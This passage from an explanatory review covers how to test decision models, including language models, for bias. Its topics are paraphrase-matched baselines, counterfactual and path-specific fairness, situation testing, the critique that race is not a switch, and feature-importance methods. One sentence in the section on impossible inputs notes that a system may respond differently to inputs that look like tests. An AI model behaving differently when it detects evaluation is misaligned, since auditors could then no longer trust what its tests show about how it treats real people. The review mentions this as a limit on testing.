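Yang and colleagues propose comparing the edit of interest with a baseline edit that should not affect the decision. The two edits must be similar in size. When the team paraphrased medical descriptions more heavily, changing 60% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 5%, the flip rate on one question rose from 6% to 14%. A gender swap that changes few words would therefore look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase.

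To avoid this, the team counted how many tokens each edit of interest changed, then had GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, paraphrase the same case until about as many tokens had changed. For a gender swap that altered one token, the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache". The team then tested whether the swap changed the answers of the model being tested more than the paraphrase did.

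Rerunning the unchanged case cannot replace this baseline. Ul Haq and colleagues tested a decision model called Laya that gave identical scores in all seven runs. Yet adding a single line to a CV, even "Gender: Male", usually moved the candidate down a place or two. Adding a name or a line about gender, ethnicity or origin pushed 12% to 24% of shortlisted candidates off the list, whichever group the line named.

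### Old audits with a new baseline

In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite descriptions of patients. Some rewrites swapped or removed the patient's gender, and others made the patient sound hesitant or "colorful", with exclamations and words like "really". Four language models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, should see a doctor, and needed tests or other resources. The models' answers were less consistent between the original and rewritten descriptions than the students'. Gourabathina and colleagues suggested that the models might be relying on cues about gender and style.

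Yang and colleagues repeated the test with two Llama models on 100 of the descriptions and added matched paraphrases. Four kinds of rewrite, three questions, two models and five measures gave 120 tests. Some would look significant by chance, so the team applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of tests in a group, here 12. Only 5 of the 120 tests remained significant, and none of these showed an effect of gender. All five involved the colorful rewrites and the smaller model, which changed its answer about home care 17 percentage points more often after a colorful rewrite than after the paraphrase.

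The re-analysis undermines the explanation that Gourabathina and colleagues gave, but not their observation that the models were less steady than the students. Yang and colleagues tested only models, so their results don't show whether students are also steadier than models under plain paraphrasing. The sample was also small, and on the question about tests, the smaller model answered "yes" for 99 of the 100 original descriptions, which left few answers that could flip.

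The conclusion about gender is better supported than the one about style. Gender edits also failed to stand out against a much weaker baseline, the added sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Style edits often did stand out against it, but they typically changed about half the tokens or more, so a single added sentence was not a fair comparison. The matched paraphrases often changed too little as well. Among the edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens, only 22% got a paraphrase of nearly the same size.

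In a separate analysis, Yang and colleagues compared the rewrites with repeated runs of the original text. This comparison showed an effect in 14 of the 24 combinations of rewrite, question and model. Only two of those 14 also showed an effect when the rewrites were compared with the paraphrases.

A method that dismisses so many effects might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues ran two checks. First they swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The answers flipped in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more than after a paraphrase. Then they asked the same question after making the patient one year older, which should not affect the answer. The larger model showed no effect. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed none, and the KL divergence barely crossed the 5% threshold.

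The method also confirmed a bias that researchers expected. Yang and colleagues took 4,472 biographies of professors and nurses from Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and had two Qwen3 models classify them by profession. Changing the gender in a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, compared with a paraphrase of the same biography. If a model was evenly split on a biography, that would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%. But few biographies were that close, and the models' log-odds typically lay 15 or 20 units from the average. The larger model's flip rate was therefore only 0.7 percentage points higher after a gender swap than after a paraphrase, so a tester who looked only at the flip rate would probably have called the model unbiased.

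The results on Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain, are harder to interpret. An earlier study had found that GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model, was more likely to deny pain treatment to Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared eight groups defined by race and gender and found significant differences in 5 of the 28 comparisons. In four of these five, a matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. The paraphrase results alone are weak evidence against racial bias, because two significant effects can differ in size or direction.

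A regression that took direction into account gives better evidence. Changing a patient from a White man to an Asian man shifted GPT-2's log-odds of treatment by just $-0.004$ relative to the paraphrases. Two Qwen3 models showed no significant racial effect either. With only 50 cases, the regression could have missed a modest effect.

### Whether a paraphrase is neutral

The method assumes that paraphrasing leaves the correct decision unchanged. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a small rewording in a medical text can affect how serious a symptom sounds or how reliable the patient seems. A paraphrase that changes the meaning makes the baseline too high, so the test may miss real effects. They therefore treat a null result as a failure to distinguish the edit's effect from that of a paraphrase, not as proof that the fact has no effect.

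A paraphrase that changes the same number of tokens as the factual edit is still an imperfect baseline. "Male" and "somewhat" may each be one token, but they are not equally important in a medical description. A tester could use several paraphrases for each case to see how much the baseline depends on the choice of paraphrase.

Having people check whether two texts are equivalent helps, but it doesn't guarantee that models will treat the texts alike. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), raters largely agreed about whether reworded instructions described the same evaluation, but language models acting as judges still gave inconsistent verdicts across the versions.

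In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) wrote 102 fictional CVs, rewrote each in four ways, and used a program to reject any version that lost a required fact or gained an unsupported skill. Of the 510 versions, including the originals, 505 passed. They had six small open models score each CV separately, then used the scores to rank candidates in pairs. Rewriting the CVs changed the ranking in 29% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model.

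These rates probably overstate the practical harm. A fifth of the comparisons were between candidates with the same level of qualification, where a changed result may do little damage. Some rewrites were also less neutral than others. One kind imitated the errors software makes when extracting text from a document, which may have made the same facts harder to find. With one model, these rewrites changed 47% of results, while rewrites that only added redundant wording changed 25%. A tester who used the rewrites with imitated errors as a baseline would find it much harder to detect an effect of race or gender.

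### A direction hidden by equal flip rates

Comparing flip rates can also hide a bias when the paraphrase is perfectly neutral. Suppose the tester with 1,000 pairs also paraphrases every application, with these invented results:

| | Name change | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Approval to rejection | 70 | 55 |
| Rejection to approval | 40 | 55 |
| Flip rate | 11% | 11% |
| Change in approval rate | −3 points | 0 points |
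| McNemar's statistic | 7.6 | 0.01 |

The flip rates are equal, but only the name change puts anyone at a systematic disadvantage.

The divergences have the same weakness. Suppose rewording shifts the log-odds by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and changing the name has the same random effect but also lowers the log-odds by 0.3 in every case. The average squared shift, which the JSD roughly tracks when shifts are small, is 1 for rewording and 1.09 for the name change. With 100 cases of each, this difference is less than half its standard error, too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the average signed shifts is 0.3, about twice its standard error.

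Yang and colleagues re-examined DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark that asks models for yes-or-no decisions about people described by age, race and gender. They started from a white 60-year-old man, changed one attribute at a time, and compared 14 such changes with matched paraphrases in 70 scenarios. Describing the person as Black raised the larger Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, enough to raise a 50% chance to 73%. However, none of the 14 changes had an effect significantly different from that of a paraphrase.

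All of these tests measured how far the answers moved, but not in which direction. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because the design compares several categories with one reference person, so it has no natural pair of opposite swaps. A tester could still make a signed comparison by subtracting the paraphrase's shift from the shift for "Black" in each scenario and checking whether the average differs from zero. Without that, the result shows that the paraphrases moved the answers about as much as the swaps did, but not whether the model systematically favored one group.

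McNemar's test avoids part of this problem, because flips with no overall direction tend to cancel out, but it cannot rule out a direction that comes from the wording. Ul Haq and colleagues found that adding a man's name to an anonymous CV lowered its rank with Jev by 0.37 places on average, while adding a woman's name lowered it by 0.12. Comparing the two edits shows a slight preference for women, whereas someone who tested only the women's names might conclude that Jev penalizes women. The fairest comparison is therefore between two edits of the same form.

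### Adding a real company to the prompt

A well-built comparison can still mislead if the test prompt is too simple. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) gave language models real résumés and changed the name and pronouns to signal race and gender. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. In a simple version of the task, interview rates were nearly the same across groups.

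Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, job locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. When the company was Meta and the models answered only "yes" or "no", Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o recommended Black candidates for interviews 6 to 9 percentage points more often than White candidates with the same résumé. For Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Whenever a bias appeared, it favored Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

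The test had no paraphrase baseline, but general sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain gaps that are always in the same direction. The diversity language on Meta's page does not seem to cause them either, since similar gaps remained after Karvonen and Marks deleted it.

Part of the increase could come from the models becoming more selective. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting and 40% in the realistic one, and a preference changes more decisions when fewer of them are near-certain. If all the résumés in a setting had the same chance of acceptance, the log-odds shift that produces a 2-point gap at 87% acceptance would produce a gap of about 4 points at 40%. That is well short of 11 points, although the preference in the simple setting could have been larger than the 2-point gap suggests if most acceptances there were not close calls. Comparing the models' probabilities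 in both settings would help to show whether the bias is new or was already present but rarely changed the yes-or-no answers.

When the models had to write a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, the racial gap with Meta's details disappeared. It came back when the prompt also said to accept only candidates in roughly the top 10%. In that test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced Claude 4 Sonnet, which had rejected almost everyone.

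## What else must change when one fact changes

The testers who swapped names on résumés could leave the rest of the page alone because nothing else on it depended on the name. Changing other facts can affect more than one entry. *CAFÉ* (Mazhar and Galhotra, 2026) describes a model that predicts loan defaults from inputs that include an applicant's location and commute distance. If a tester changes only the location, the application describes someone who moved but still travels exactly as far to work. If the tester also recalculates the distance, two entries have changed. Either version could be said to change only one thing, since the first changes one entry and the second changes one fact and what follows from it.

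### Direct and total effects

Let $a$ be the fact under test, $x$ the other entries in the file and $f$ the decision policy. Write $x_{a'}$ for the values the other entries would have taken if the fact had been $a'$. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = f(a', x) - f(a, x), \qquad \text{total effect} = f(a', x_{a'}) - f(a, x).$$

Suppose the lender bans the use of precise location and retrains its model without it. The direct effect of location is now zero, but the total effect may not be, because moving house still changes the commute distance, which changes the predicted risk. Income stays the same in both tests. In Mazhar and Galhotra's example, it varies with location only because the two share a cause, so moving an applicant would not change what she earns.

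The total effect for a particular person requires a counterfactual, which takes three steps to compute. Take an invented bank that approves loans at an income of 45 or more (in thousands of pounds). Incomes follow the rule

$$\text{income} = 30 + 10 \times \text{gender} + \text{background},$$

where gender is 0 or 1 and background stands for everything else that affects a person's income. The bank refuses an applicant with gender 0 and an income of 38.

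1. **Infer the background.** Since 38 = 30 + 0 + background, her background is 8.
2. **Apply the change.** Set gender to 1 and keep the background at 8.
3. **Recompute the consequences.** Her income becomes 30 + 10 + 8 = 48, and the bank approves the loan.

Changing only the gender entry would have left her income at 38, and the bank would still have refused the loan. By that test, the bank's rule does not respond to gender itself. The three-step test also changes her income to what she would have earned if she had been of the other gender, and with that income she would have got the loan.

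The answer is specific to this applicant because it uses their inferred background. Someone with gender 0 and an income of 33 has a background of 3. If their gender changed, their income would be only 43, so the bank would still refuse. Among gender-0 applicants, the decision flips only for those with incomes from 35 up to 45. Real files rarely determine the background so exactly. When a consequence is a category, such as a type of job, several backgrounds fit the same file, and Mazhar and Galhotra average the model's predictions over backgrounds that fit.

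A policy can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose the bank lowers the threshold to 35 for gender 0 and keeps 45 for gender 1. The applicant with an income of 38 gets her loan, as she would if her gender were 1 and her income therefore 48, and the total effect of gender is zero for everyone. But if a tester changes only the gender entry on her file, the bank applies the threshold of 45 and refuses her. To pass both tests, a policy would have to ignore the gender entry and make the same decision at any income as at that income plus 10. If it also never refuses a higher income while accepting a lower one, it must approve everybody or nobody. The tester therefore has to choose which effect should be zero.

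### Counterfactual fairness

In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed that the total effect of a protected attribute, such as race or gender, should be zero for each individual. They called this counterfactual fairness. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, give a formal condition, which in simpler notation is

$$\Pr(D_a = d \mid a, x) = \Pr(D_{a'} = d \mid a, x).$$

Here $a$ is the actual value of the person's protected attribute, $x$ is the rest of the file, and $D$ is the decision. The left side is the probability of decision $d$ with the attribute unchanged, and the right side is its probability after the three steps change the attribute to $a'$. The bank with a single threshold fails this condition, but the bank with two thresholds passes because it effectively lends to anyone whose background is at least 5.

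Earlier fairness criteria compared statistics such as approval rates or error rates across groups. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) argue that such criteria cannot settle questions of fairness because they depend only on observed data. In their view, people should ask what they are willing to assume about the process that produced the data, rather than which criterion is right. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), who also introduced counterfactual fairness, go further in their review *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that any approach to fairness needs causal reasoning.

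Deleting a protected attribute from the data removes its direct effect but can leave most of its total effect. Mazhar and Galhotra trained a model to predict income from 24,129 census records in the standard Adult dataset, then retrained it without the column for sex. When they changed only the sex entry, they found no influence. When they let the other entries change in response, they estimated that 94% of the original influence remained. Much of it passed through the family relationship column, which records whether a person is a husband or a wife.

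### Comparing an applicant with people like her

A person who complains of discrimination by a human official cannot ask the official to decide again with her gender changed. Situation testing, which data analysts adapted from a legal procedure of the same name, looks for similar people instead. For a woman who applied for a loan, the analyst finds the $k$ women and the $k$ men whose files most resemble hers, and computes

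$$\Delta p = p_c - p_t,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of those women whom the bank refused and $p_t$ is the share of those men. A positive difference marks a possible case of discrimination.

Alvarez and Ruggieri changed how the men in the comparison are chosen. They first compute what the woman's file would have looked like if she had been a man, then pick the men who most resemble that counterfactual file. They still pick women who resemble her actual file. In their example, a woman has a salary of $35,000 and a balance of $7,048, and her counterfactual file has a salary of $50,796 and a balance of $13,852.

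Alvarez and Ruggieri tried both methods on 5,000 synthetic loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women. In the equations that generated the data, being a woman lowered a person's salary by $15,000 on average and also lowered her balance. The bank approved an application if salary plus five times the balance exceeded $225,000. The other dataset came from a survey of 21,790 real applicants to US law schools, but Alvarez and Ruggieri invented the admission rule, which weighted undergraduate grades at 60% and test scores at 40%. The table shows how many applicants each method flagged with $k = 15$. The last column gives the number of those applicants whose own decision would have changed from refusal to approval in the counterfactual.

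| Data and attribute | Situation testing | Counterfactual version | Applicant's own counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, gender | 55 | 288 | 376 |
| Law school, race | 33 | 256 | 231 |
| Law school, gender | 77 | 78 | 56 |

The 55 loan cases from ordinary situation testing are puzzling because the bank's rule never reads gender, so gender's direct effect is exactly zero for every applicant. The cases probably arose from imperfect matching near the cut-off. The matched women's salaries and balances gave them an average score of about $224,800, just below the threshold, while the matched men averaged about $227,900, just above it. Yet 44 of the 55 cases passed a test of statistical significance. It is better to measure the direct effect by editing the file and rerunning the decision-maker, and to use situation testing only when rerunning is impossible.

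The counterfactual version flagged the same 55 women and 233 more. On average, the bank had refused 92% of the women whose files resembled those of the additional 233. It had refused 99% of men with similar finances, so ordinary situation testing did not flag the additional women. But it had refused only 5% of the men who resembled the women's male counterparts. The bank was passing on a disadvantage that had arisen before anyone applied. Alvarez and Ruggieri designed the method for indirect discrimination under EU law, where an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. They describe a flagged case only as potential discrimination.

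They also argue that a policy can be counterfactually fair to an applicant and still discriminate. When they added each woman and her counterpart to the two groups, the method flagged 420 women, including all 376 whose own decision would have changed. For the other 44, the bank treated the woman and her counterpart alike but their neighbors differently. This is informative about people near the threshold but is weaker evidence about the woman herself, since a fixed rule would have given her and her counterpart the same decision. The number of cases also depends on the size of the groups. With $k = 250$ instead of 15, and without the added pairs, the counterfactual version flagged 534 women.

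In the law-school data, the choice of what to change made an even larger difference. When Alvarez and Ruggieri changed race and gender in separate tests, only 8 non-white women were flagged in both. When they treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute, 130 were flagged.

### Allowing some paths and forbidding others

Counterfactual fairness forbids a protected attribute from influencing a prediction, directly or indirectly. *Shortcomings of Counterfactual Fairness and a Proposed Modification* (2020) objects that this rules out permissible differences as well as wrongful ones. The paper counts an influence as wrongful only where it exceeds the attribute's causal relevance to the outcome being predicted.

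Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, are the usual example of a more selective approach. *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) distinguishes two paths from gender to admission, one direct and one through the choice of department, because women applied more often to certain departments. The direct path is unfair, but the path through departments could count as either, depending on whether one holds the university responsible for who applies where.

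A path-specific test measures the effect of an attribute along chosen paths only. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) gives a procedure in which the tester works through the variables in causal order, passing on the values for the changed attribute along the chosen paths and the original values along all others. If the tester chooses every path, the result is the ordinary counterfactual. In the bank example, gender affects the decision only through income. Whether the applicant with 38 has a complaint therefore depends on whether that path is unfair, and calculation cannot settle that.

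In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) let a regulator decide which inputs are "allowed". A bank might argue, for instance, that salary should be allowed because it could not lend without considering it. The bank's system counts as fair if changing the sensitive attributes never alters a decision while the allowed inputs stay fixed.

Allowing an input can make a fair system unfair. In one example, men have high salaries and high impulsivity, and women have low salaries and low impulsivity. The bank approves anyone with a high salary or low impulsivity, so it approves everybody, and gender makes no difference. If the regulator allows salary as an input, the test changes a woman's gender but keeps her salary low. Her impulsivity becomes high, so the bank refuses her. The total effect of gender was zero only because its effects through salary and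 impulsivity cancelled out. Mazhar and Galhotra built the same pattern into a simulated model, where paths with effects of +0.53 and −0.50 gave a total close to zero.

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, would count such cancelling paths as unfair even if the regulator allowed nothing. In his example, an employer hires an applicant only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy objects to religious applicants and Cindy objects to everyone else, so nobody gets the job and changing an applicant's religion never changes the outcome. The hiring process is therefore counterfactually fair, even though a religious applicant lost the job because Billy objected to her religion.

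Beckers proposes asking what actually caused the decision. Roughly, a fact is a cause if it belongs to a set of facts that is enough to produce the outcome, and replacing it with the alternative fact would make the set no longer enough. The applicant's religion is enough to produce a rejection through Billy, while its absence is not. Under this definition, a process is fair if a protected attribute never causes a decision along a route made up entirely of unfair paths.

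The bank that approves everybody has the same structure as Billy and Cindy's employer. With no allowed inputs, Chockler and Halpern call it fair, while under Beckers's definition it is unfair if both paths are unfair. They disagree about whether fairness concerns the decision a person gets or the grounds for it. The outcome seems natural to check if a regulator wants to know whether anyone lost a loan. Beckers's definition is more informative for a tester who wants to know what a policy depends on, because it finds a dependence that changing the attribute alone would never reveal.

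Applying either definition requires knowing which inputs carry information about the protected attribute. Chockler and Halpern point out that a proxy need not be a consequence of the attribute. For example, parents' religion predicts an applicant's religion but precedes it. A bank's system might also read an applicant's religious holidays from social media without containing any link between those holidays and the applicant's religion, so editing the religion entry would leave the holidays unchanged. The regulator must therefore also check whether the disallowed inputs reveal anything about the sensitive attributes beyond what the allowed inputs reveal. Even an allowed input can encode a sensitive attribute, as when Chockler and Halpern imagine a bank that converts salaries to its own currency units and sets the last digit to 0 for men and 1 for women.

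### The objection that race and sex are not switches

All these tests change a person's race or sex on paper. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2018 that they rest on a mistaken idea of what race is. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in an earlier version of their paper, and *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) both summarize parts of her argument.

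1. On the usual account, an employer discriminates against a person if it would have treated her better had she been of another race and everything else had been the same. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) finds this idea both in the design of audit studies and in the US Supreme Court's "but-for" test.
2. That comparison makes sense only if race can change by itself, as skin color might.
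3. Race cannot change by itself, because it is a social category. Societies used it to divide people, and the division shaped where generations of them could live, study and work. Those circumstances are part of what it means to belong to a race.
4. So a test that changes race and keeps everything else the same does not change race. It changes a label or an appearance, and it treats two people as alike when the same income may have cost one of them far more effort.

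If the premises hold, the usual test does not measure what it is meant to measure. The argument depends most on the third premise. Someone could agree that race shaped people's circumstances and still regard those circumstances as effects of race rather than part of it.

Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that race and sex are social categories, but reply that the critics overlook that, in a properly specified causal model, changing race also changes the facts that depend on it. This answers the complaint that everything else is kept the same, and is a good reason to prefer the total effect when the question is about social disadvantage.

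It does not answer a stronger version of the objection, which Lily Hu and Kohler-Hausmann applied to sex in 2020. An arrow from sex to choice of department in a causal diagram treats the two as separate things and says that sex causes the choice. If the patterns of study and work associated with women are part of what sex is as a social category, no such arrow exists. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) makes a related criticism of path-specific methods, which still change race at the top of a diagram and trace the effects that follow.

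In the census data, sex is linked to the relationship column by definition rather than by cause. If a tester changes a married man's sex and keeps him married, "husband" becomes "wife" because of what the words mean, with no process in between that could have gone differently. Mazhar and Galhotra treat this link as causal. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can still respond to sex, but it would be a strange way to describe how sex affects someone's life.

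Another reply is to change what the model is given instead of trying to change anyone's race. Gao and colleagues changed only the name on a job application shown to a model. This intervention is well defined whatever race is, because both versions of the application exist and anyone can run the model on them. The reply is stronger for a model than for a human employer, because the model receives only the application, while an employer might later meet the applicant.

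The reply has limits, however, because the test measures a reaction to a signal, and a name may also suggest class or age. Different signals of the same attribute can give different results, as Arcuschin and colleagues found when they varied how they indicated gender. To call a reaction to names racial discrimination, the tester has to know what those names mean in a particular society, and the critics say the simple causal account leaves out this kind of social knowledge. A model that ignores names may still disadvantage Black applicants through their schools or postcodes. So the reply justifies the direct test as a test of the model, but it does not show that the total effect of race is well defined.

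### When the assumed graph is wrong

A direct test of a model needs no theory of how the facts in a file affect one another, but calculating the total effect does. The result depends on a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, and on a rule for each arrow. In the bank example, suppose that gender itself causes only half of the income gap among applicants, and the other half comes from who chooses to apply. The 10 in the equation should then be 5. The refused applicant still has a background of 8, but her counterfactual income is 43 instead of 48, so her complaint fails even though neither she nor the bank's policy has changed.

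Data alone often cannot determine the causal graph. *Causal Humility* (2026) applied three procedures for discovering causal structure to the same features of the Adult data, and paths that matter for fairness could be visible, absent or unresolved depending on the procedure. Unrecorded common causes add to the difficulty. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reports finding no earlier work that settles whether the Berkeley decisions were fair once such causes are possible. Even the direct effect is in doubt there, because nobody can rerun the admissions decisions. Alvarez and Ruggieri say that there is no true causal model to check theirs against, and describe their model as an agreed view of the problem that need not be the only or the correct one.

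Mazhar and Galhotra tested how much a wrong graph matters by deliberately adding errors to causal graphs. Using two simulated datasets with known causal structure, Insurance and ALARM, they tried to detect whether models still depended on a feature that their developers had tried to remove. Deleting the arrow from that feature to its most influential consequence caused no missed detections, because the influence also travelled by other routes. Adding a false arrow caused false alarms on 93% of the Insurance models and 80% of the ALARM models that ignored the feature. When they randomly added, deleted or reversed a fifth of the arrows, the false-alarm rates were 27% and 40%, and the error in the estimated effect sizes roughly doubled.

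Nobody knows the correct graph for the Adult data, so the tests used only a rough declared order: demographics, then education, family status, employment, and finally hours and capital. They covered 63 graphs based on this order, some with up to a fifth of the arrows deleted. The method detected remaining influence in every model that should have had some and found none in the control models. The control result was guaranteed under these graphs, because those models read neither the removed feature nor anything later in the declared order.

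Mazhar and Galhotra conclude that a tester who is unsure about an arrow should include it, because an unnecessary arrow raises an alarm that someone can investigate, while a missing one can hide a real influence. This is sensible when every path from the feature is forbidden, as in their tests, but it fails when some paths are allowed. Suppose the regulator lets the bank use income differences that come from choice of occupation, but not those that come from unequal pay for the same work. If unequal pay accounts for 4 of the 10 points, the refused applicant's income would have been 42 without it, and the bank would still have refused her. If it accounts for 7, her income would have been 45 and she would have got the loan. The test can therefore miss a valid complaint if the graph attributes too much of the difference to occupation, or support a false one if it attributes too little.

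## Impossible inputs and overlapping causes

Changing one fact in a file can produce a case unlike any in the model's training data. For example, if all of a bank's employed applicants and none of its unemployed applicants have savings accounts, removing an employed applicant's account creates a combination that appears nowhere in the records. Such a case is called an off-distribution input, and researchers disagree about how much weight to give a model's response to it.

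### Three models that agree on every record

Suppose a model receives two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Each is 0 or 1, each value is equally common, and the two are equal in every training case. The right answer is their shared value. Three models fit the data perfectly:

$$f_1 = x_1, \qquad f_2 = x_2, \qquad f_3 = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + x_2).$$

As with the bank's savings and job entries, only an altered case can tell the three models apart. If a tester takes a case where both inputs are 1 and changes $x_1$ to 0, the models output 0, 1 and 0.5. The training data favored none of these answers, so the learning method alone determined which one the trained model gives.

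Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018), in *Supervising Feature Influence*, call this problem "covariate shift in causal testing". In their example, the inputs are age and income, and a bank's older applicants have high incomes while its younger ones have low. They define an input's influence as the probability that the decision changes when a tester replaces that input with a value drawn at random from the whole population. The influence of $x_1$ is then 1/2 for $f_1$, because the new value differs from the old one half the time, and 0 for $f_2$.

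They prove that if two models disagree on a share $\epsilon_1$ of the original cases and a share $\epsilon_2$ of the altered ones, their influences differ by at most $\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2$. Here $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree on all the original cases but disagree on half of the altered ones, and their influences differ by exactly 1/2. Another theorem shows that agreement on the original cases does little to constrain influence. Suppose a share $\gamma$ of the replacements move a case into a region that contains at most a share $\epsilon$ of the real data. Then for any model, some other model differs from it on at most $\epsilon$ of the real cases and has an influence of at least $\gamma/2$. In the example $\epsilon = 0$ and $\gamma = 1/2$, so even for a model that ignores $x_1$, some other model agrees with it on all the real cases and has an influence of at least 1/4.

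Sen and colleagues also propose a remedy. An auditor picks an input whose influence looks suspicious, a program generates cases with that input replaced, someone labels them with the right decision, and the model trains again with these cases added. They tested this on the Adult census data after removing all cases that met a random condition, which created artificial correlations. Over 20 rounds of 200 new cases each, the influences moved close to those of a model trained on the full data. Adding the same number of ordinary cases from the biased data hardly changed the influences. The remedy improved accuracy on the full data without reducing it on the biased data.

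This generalizes Bench-Capon's training on near misses and has the same weakness, because someone must know the right answers. In the experiment, the model trained on the full data supplied the labels. It can produce an answer for any input, but a loan officer could not label an impossible applicant, such as a retired six-year-old. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that labeling cases far from the data might require real experiments.

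### Cases that could occur and cases that could not

Whether the difference between $f_1$ and $f_2$ matters depends on why the two inputs always agree. In the lending example, young applicants may have low incomes only because of the town where the bank operates. If the bank opens a branch in a town where young people earn well, a model that relies on age will refuse them. The altered files resemble these future applicants, so the test reveals the fault before it harms anyone.

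Other inputs are linked in ways that make some combinations of values impossible. *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness* (2021) gives two examples: a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one, which is physically impossible, and a birth date after a graduation date, which is logically impossible. Similarly, if two inputs give the same distance in miles and in kilometers, no real journey can change one without the other. A model's response to a file where the two distances conflict is an artefact of the test.

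Many combinations are harder to classify. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) uses pregnant men as its example of an input that a model should not have to evaluate. But some trans men become pregnant, and a clerical error can record any pregnant patient as male. Even an impossible combination, such as a diastolic blood pressure higher than the systolic, can reach a model if someone enters the two readings in the wrong order. An absurd prediction for such a file is a good reason to check files before the model receives them, but poor evidence about how the model treats ordinary patients. A system may also respond differently to inputs that look like tests, so passing a test with conspicuous edits is weak evidence of how it treats real cases.

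### Whether to break the correlation

Much of the argument concerns permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. The tester shuffles the values in one column of the data among the cases and measures how much the model's errors increase. The method takes little compute because it needs no retraining, but shuffling breaks every correlation between that column and the rest.

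Hooker and Mentch, joined by Zhou in a 2021 version of their paper, showed how the shuffling method can mislead. They simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, and the first two of these had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks trained on 2,000 cases should have treated the five alike. But the method ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. It ranked the features correctly for linear models.

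Hooker and Mentch blame extrapolation, or predicting for cases far from the training data. They trained random forests on an outcome that depended on $x_1$ alone, while $x_2$ closely followed $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ produced many cases with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, a combination almost absent from the training data. A random forest averages many decision trees, and each tree predicts from the training cases it groups with the new one. Here some trees grouped the new case by $x_1$ and others by $x_2$, so the forest's prediction changed with $x_2$ even though the outcome did not. Neural networks' predictions for such cases varied widely from one trained network to the next.

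Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend breaking the correlation between inputs. They distinguish a person's real attributes from the numbers entered into the program. Only the entered numbers cause the output, and a tester can set them to anything, however the real attributes are related. They conclude that, to find out what an input does, the tester should replace it with values from its overall distribution, regardless of the other inputs' values.

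The alternative is to draw only values that fit the other inputs. With $x_2 = 1$, the only fitting value of $x_1$ is 1, so the output of $f_1$ never changes, and $x_1$ appears to have no effect even though it is the only input the model uses. Replacements drawn from the overall distribution are 0 half the time, which reveals that $f_1$ depends on $x_1$.

Janzing and colleagues are right about the causal question, but this does not refute Hooker and Mentch, who want to know which features matter for the outcome. In the forest simulation, the trained forest's predictions depend on $x_2$ even though the outcome does not. This finding is misleading for a scientist studying the outcome, but it is correct for someone testing the forest, and important if such cases can occur.

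Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, recommend shuffling so that the altered cases stay close to the real data. They trained a linear regression with interaction terms on the Boston Housing data, a standard set of 506 records of house values. Unrestricted shuffling ranked the share of land zoned for large plots as the most important feature, with an importance of about 220. One of their restricted methods gave it about 0.7.

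Restricted importance can understate how much a formula depends on correlated features. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated the correct restricted importance for Hooker and Mentch's simulation. As the correlation between the first two features rises from 0 to 0.9, the importance of each falls from 0.167 to 0.033, which is lower than the 0.044 for a feature with half their weight. These values correctly measure how much each feature adds beyond what the others reveal, but they would badly mislead someone who wanted to know what the formula depends on.

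### Deleting, masking and replacing a fact

The edit determines which of these questions a test answers. The table shows four ways to remove $x_1$ when the model is $f_1$ and both inputs are 1.

| Edit to $x_1$ | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replace it with a value from any case | The output changes half the time | It can create an impossible case |
| Replace it with a value that fits $x_2$ | The output never changes | It cannot separate $x_1$ from $x_2$ |
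| Mask it with the average, 0.5 | The output falls from 1 to 0.5 | No training case had the value 0.5 |
| Delete the column and retrain | Accuracy stays perfect | It tests a new model, which uses $x_2$ |

Retraining shows whether a feature was needed for accuracy, which helps when choosing what data to collect. Hooker and Mentch used data on hourly bicycle rentals to compare shuffling alone with shuffling followed by retraining. Temperature ranked as important under shuffling alone but unimportant after retraining, probably because the data also include a "feels like" temperature that could replace it.

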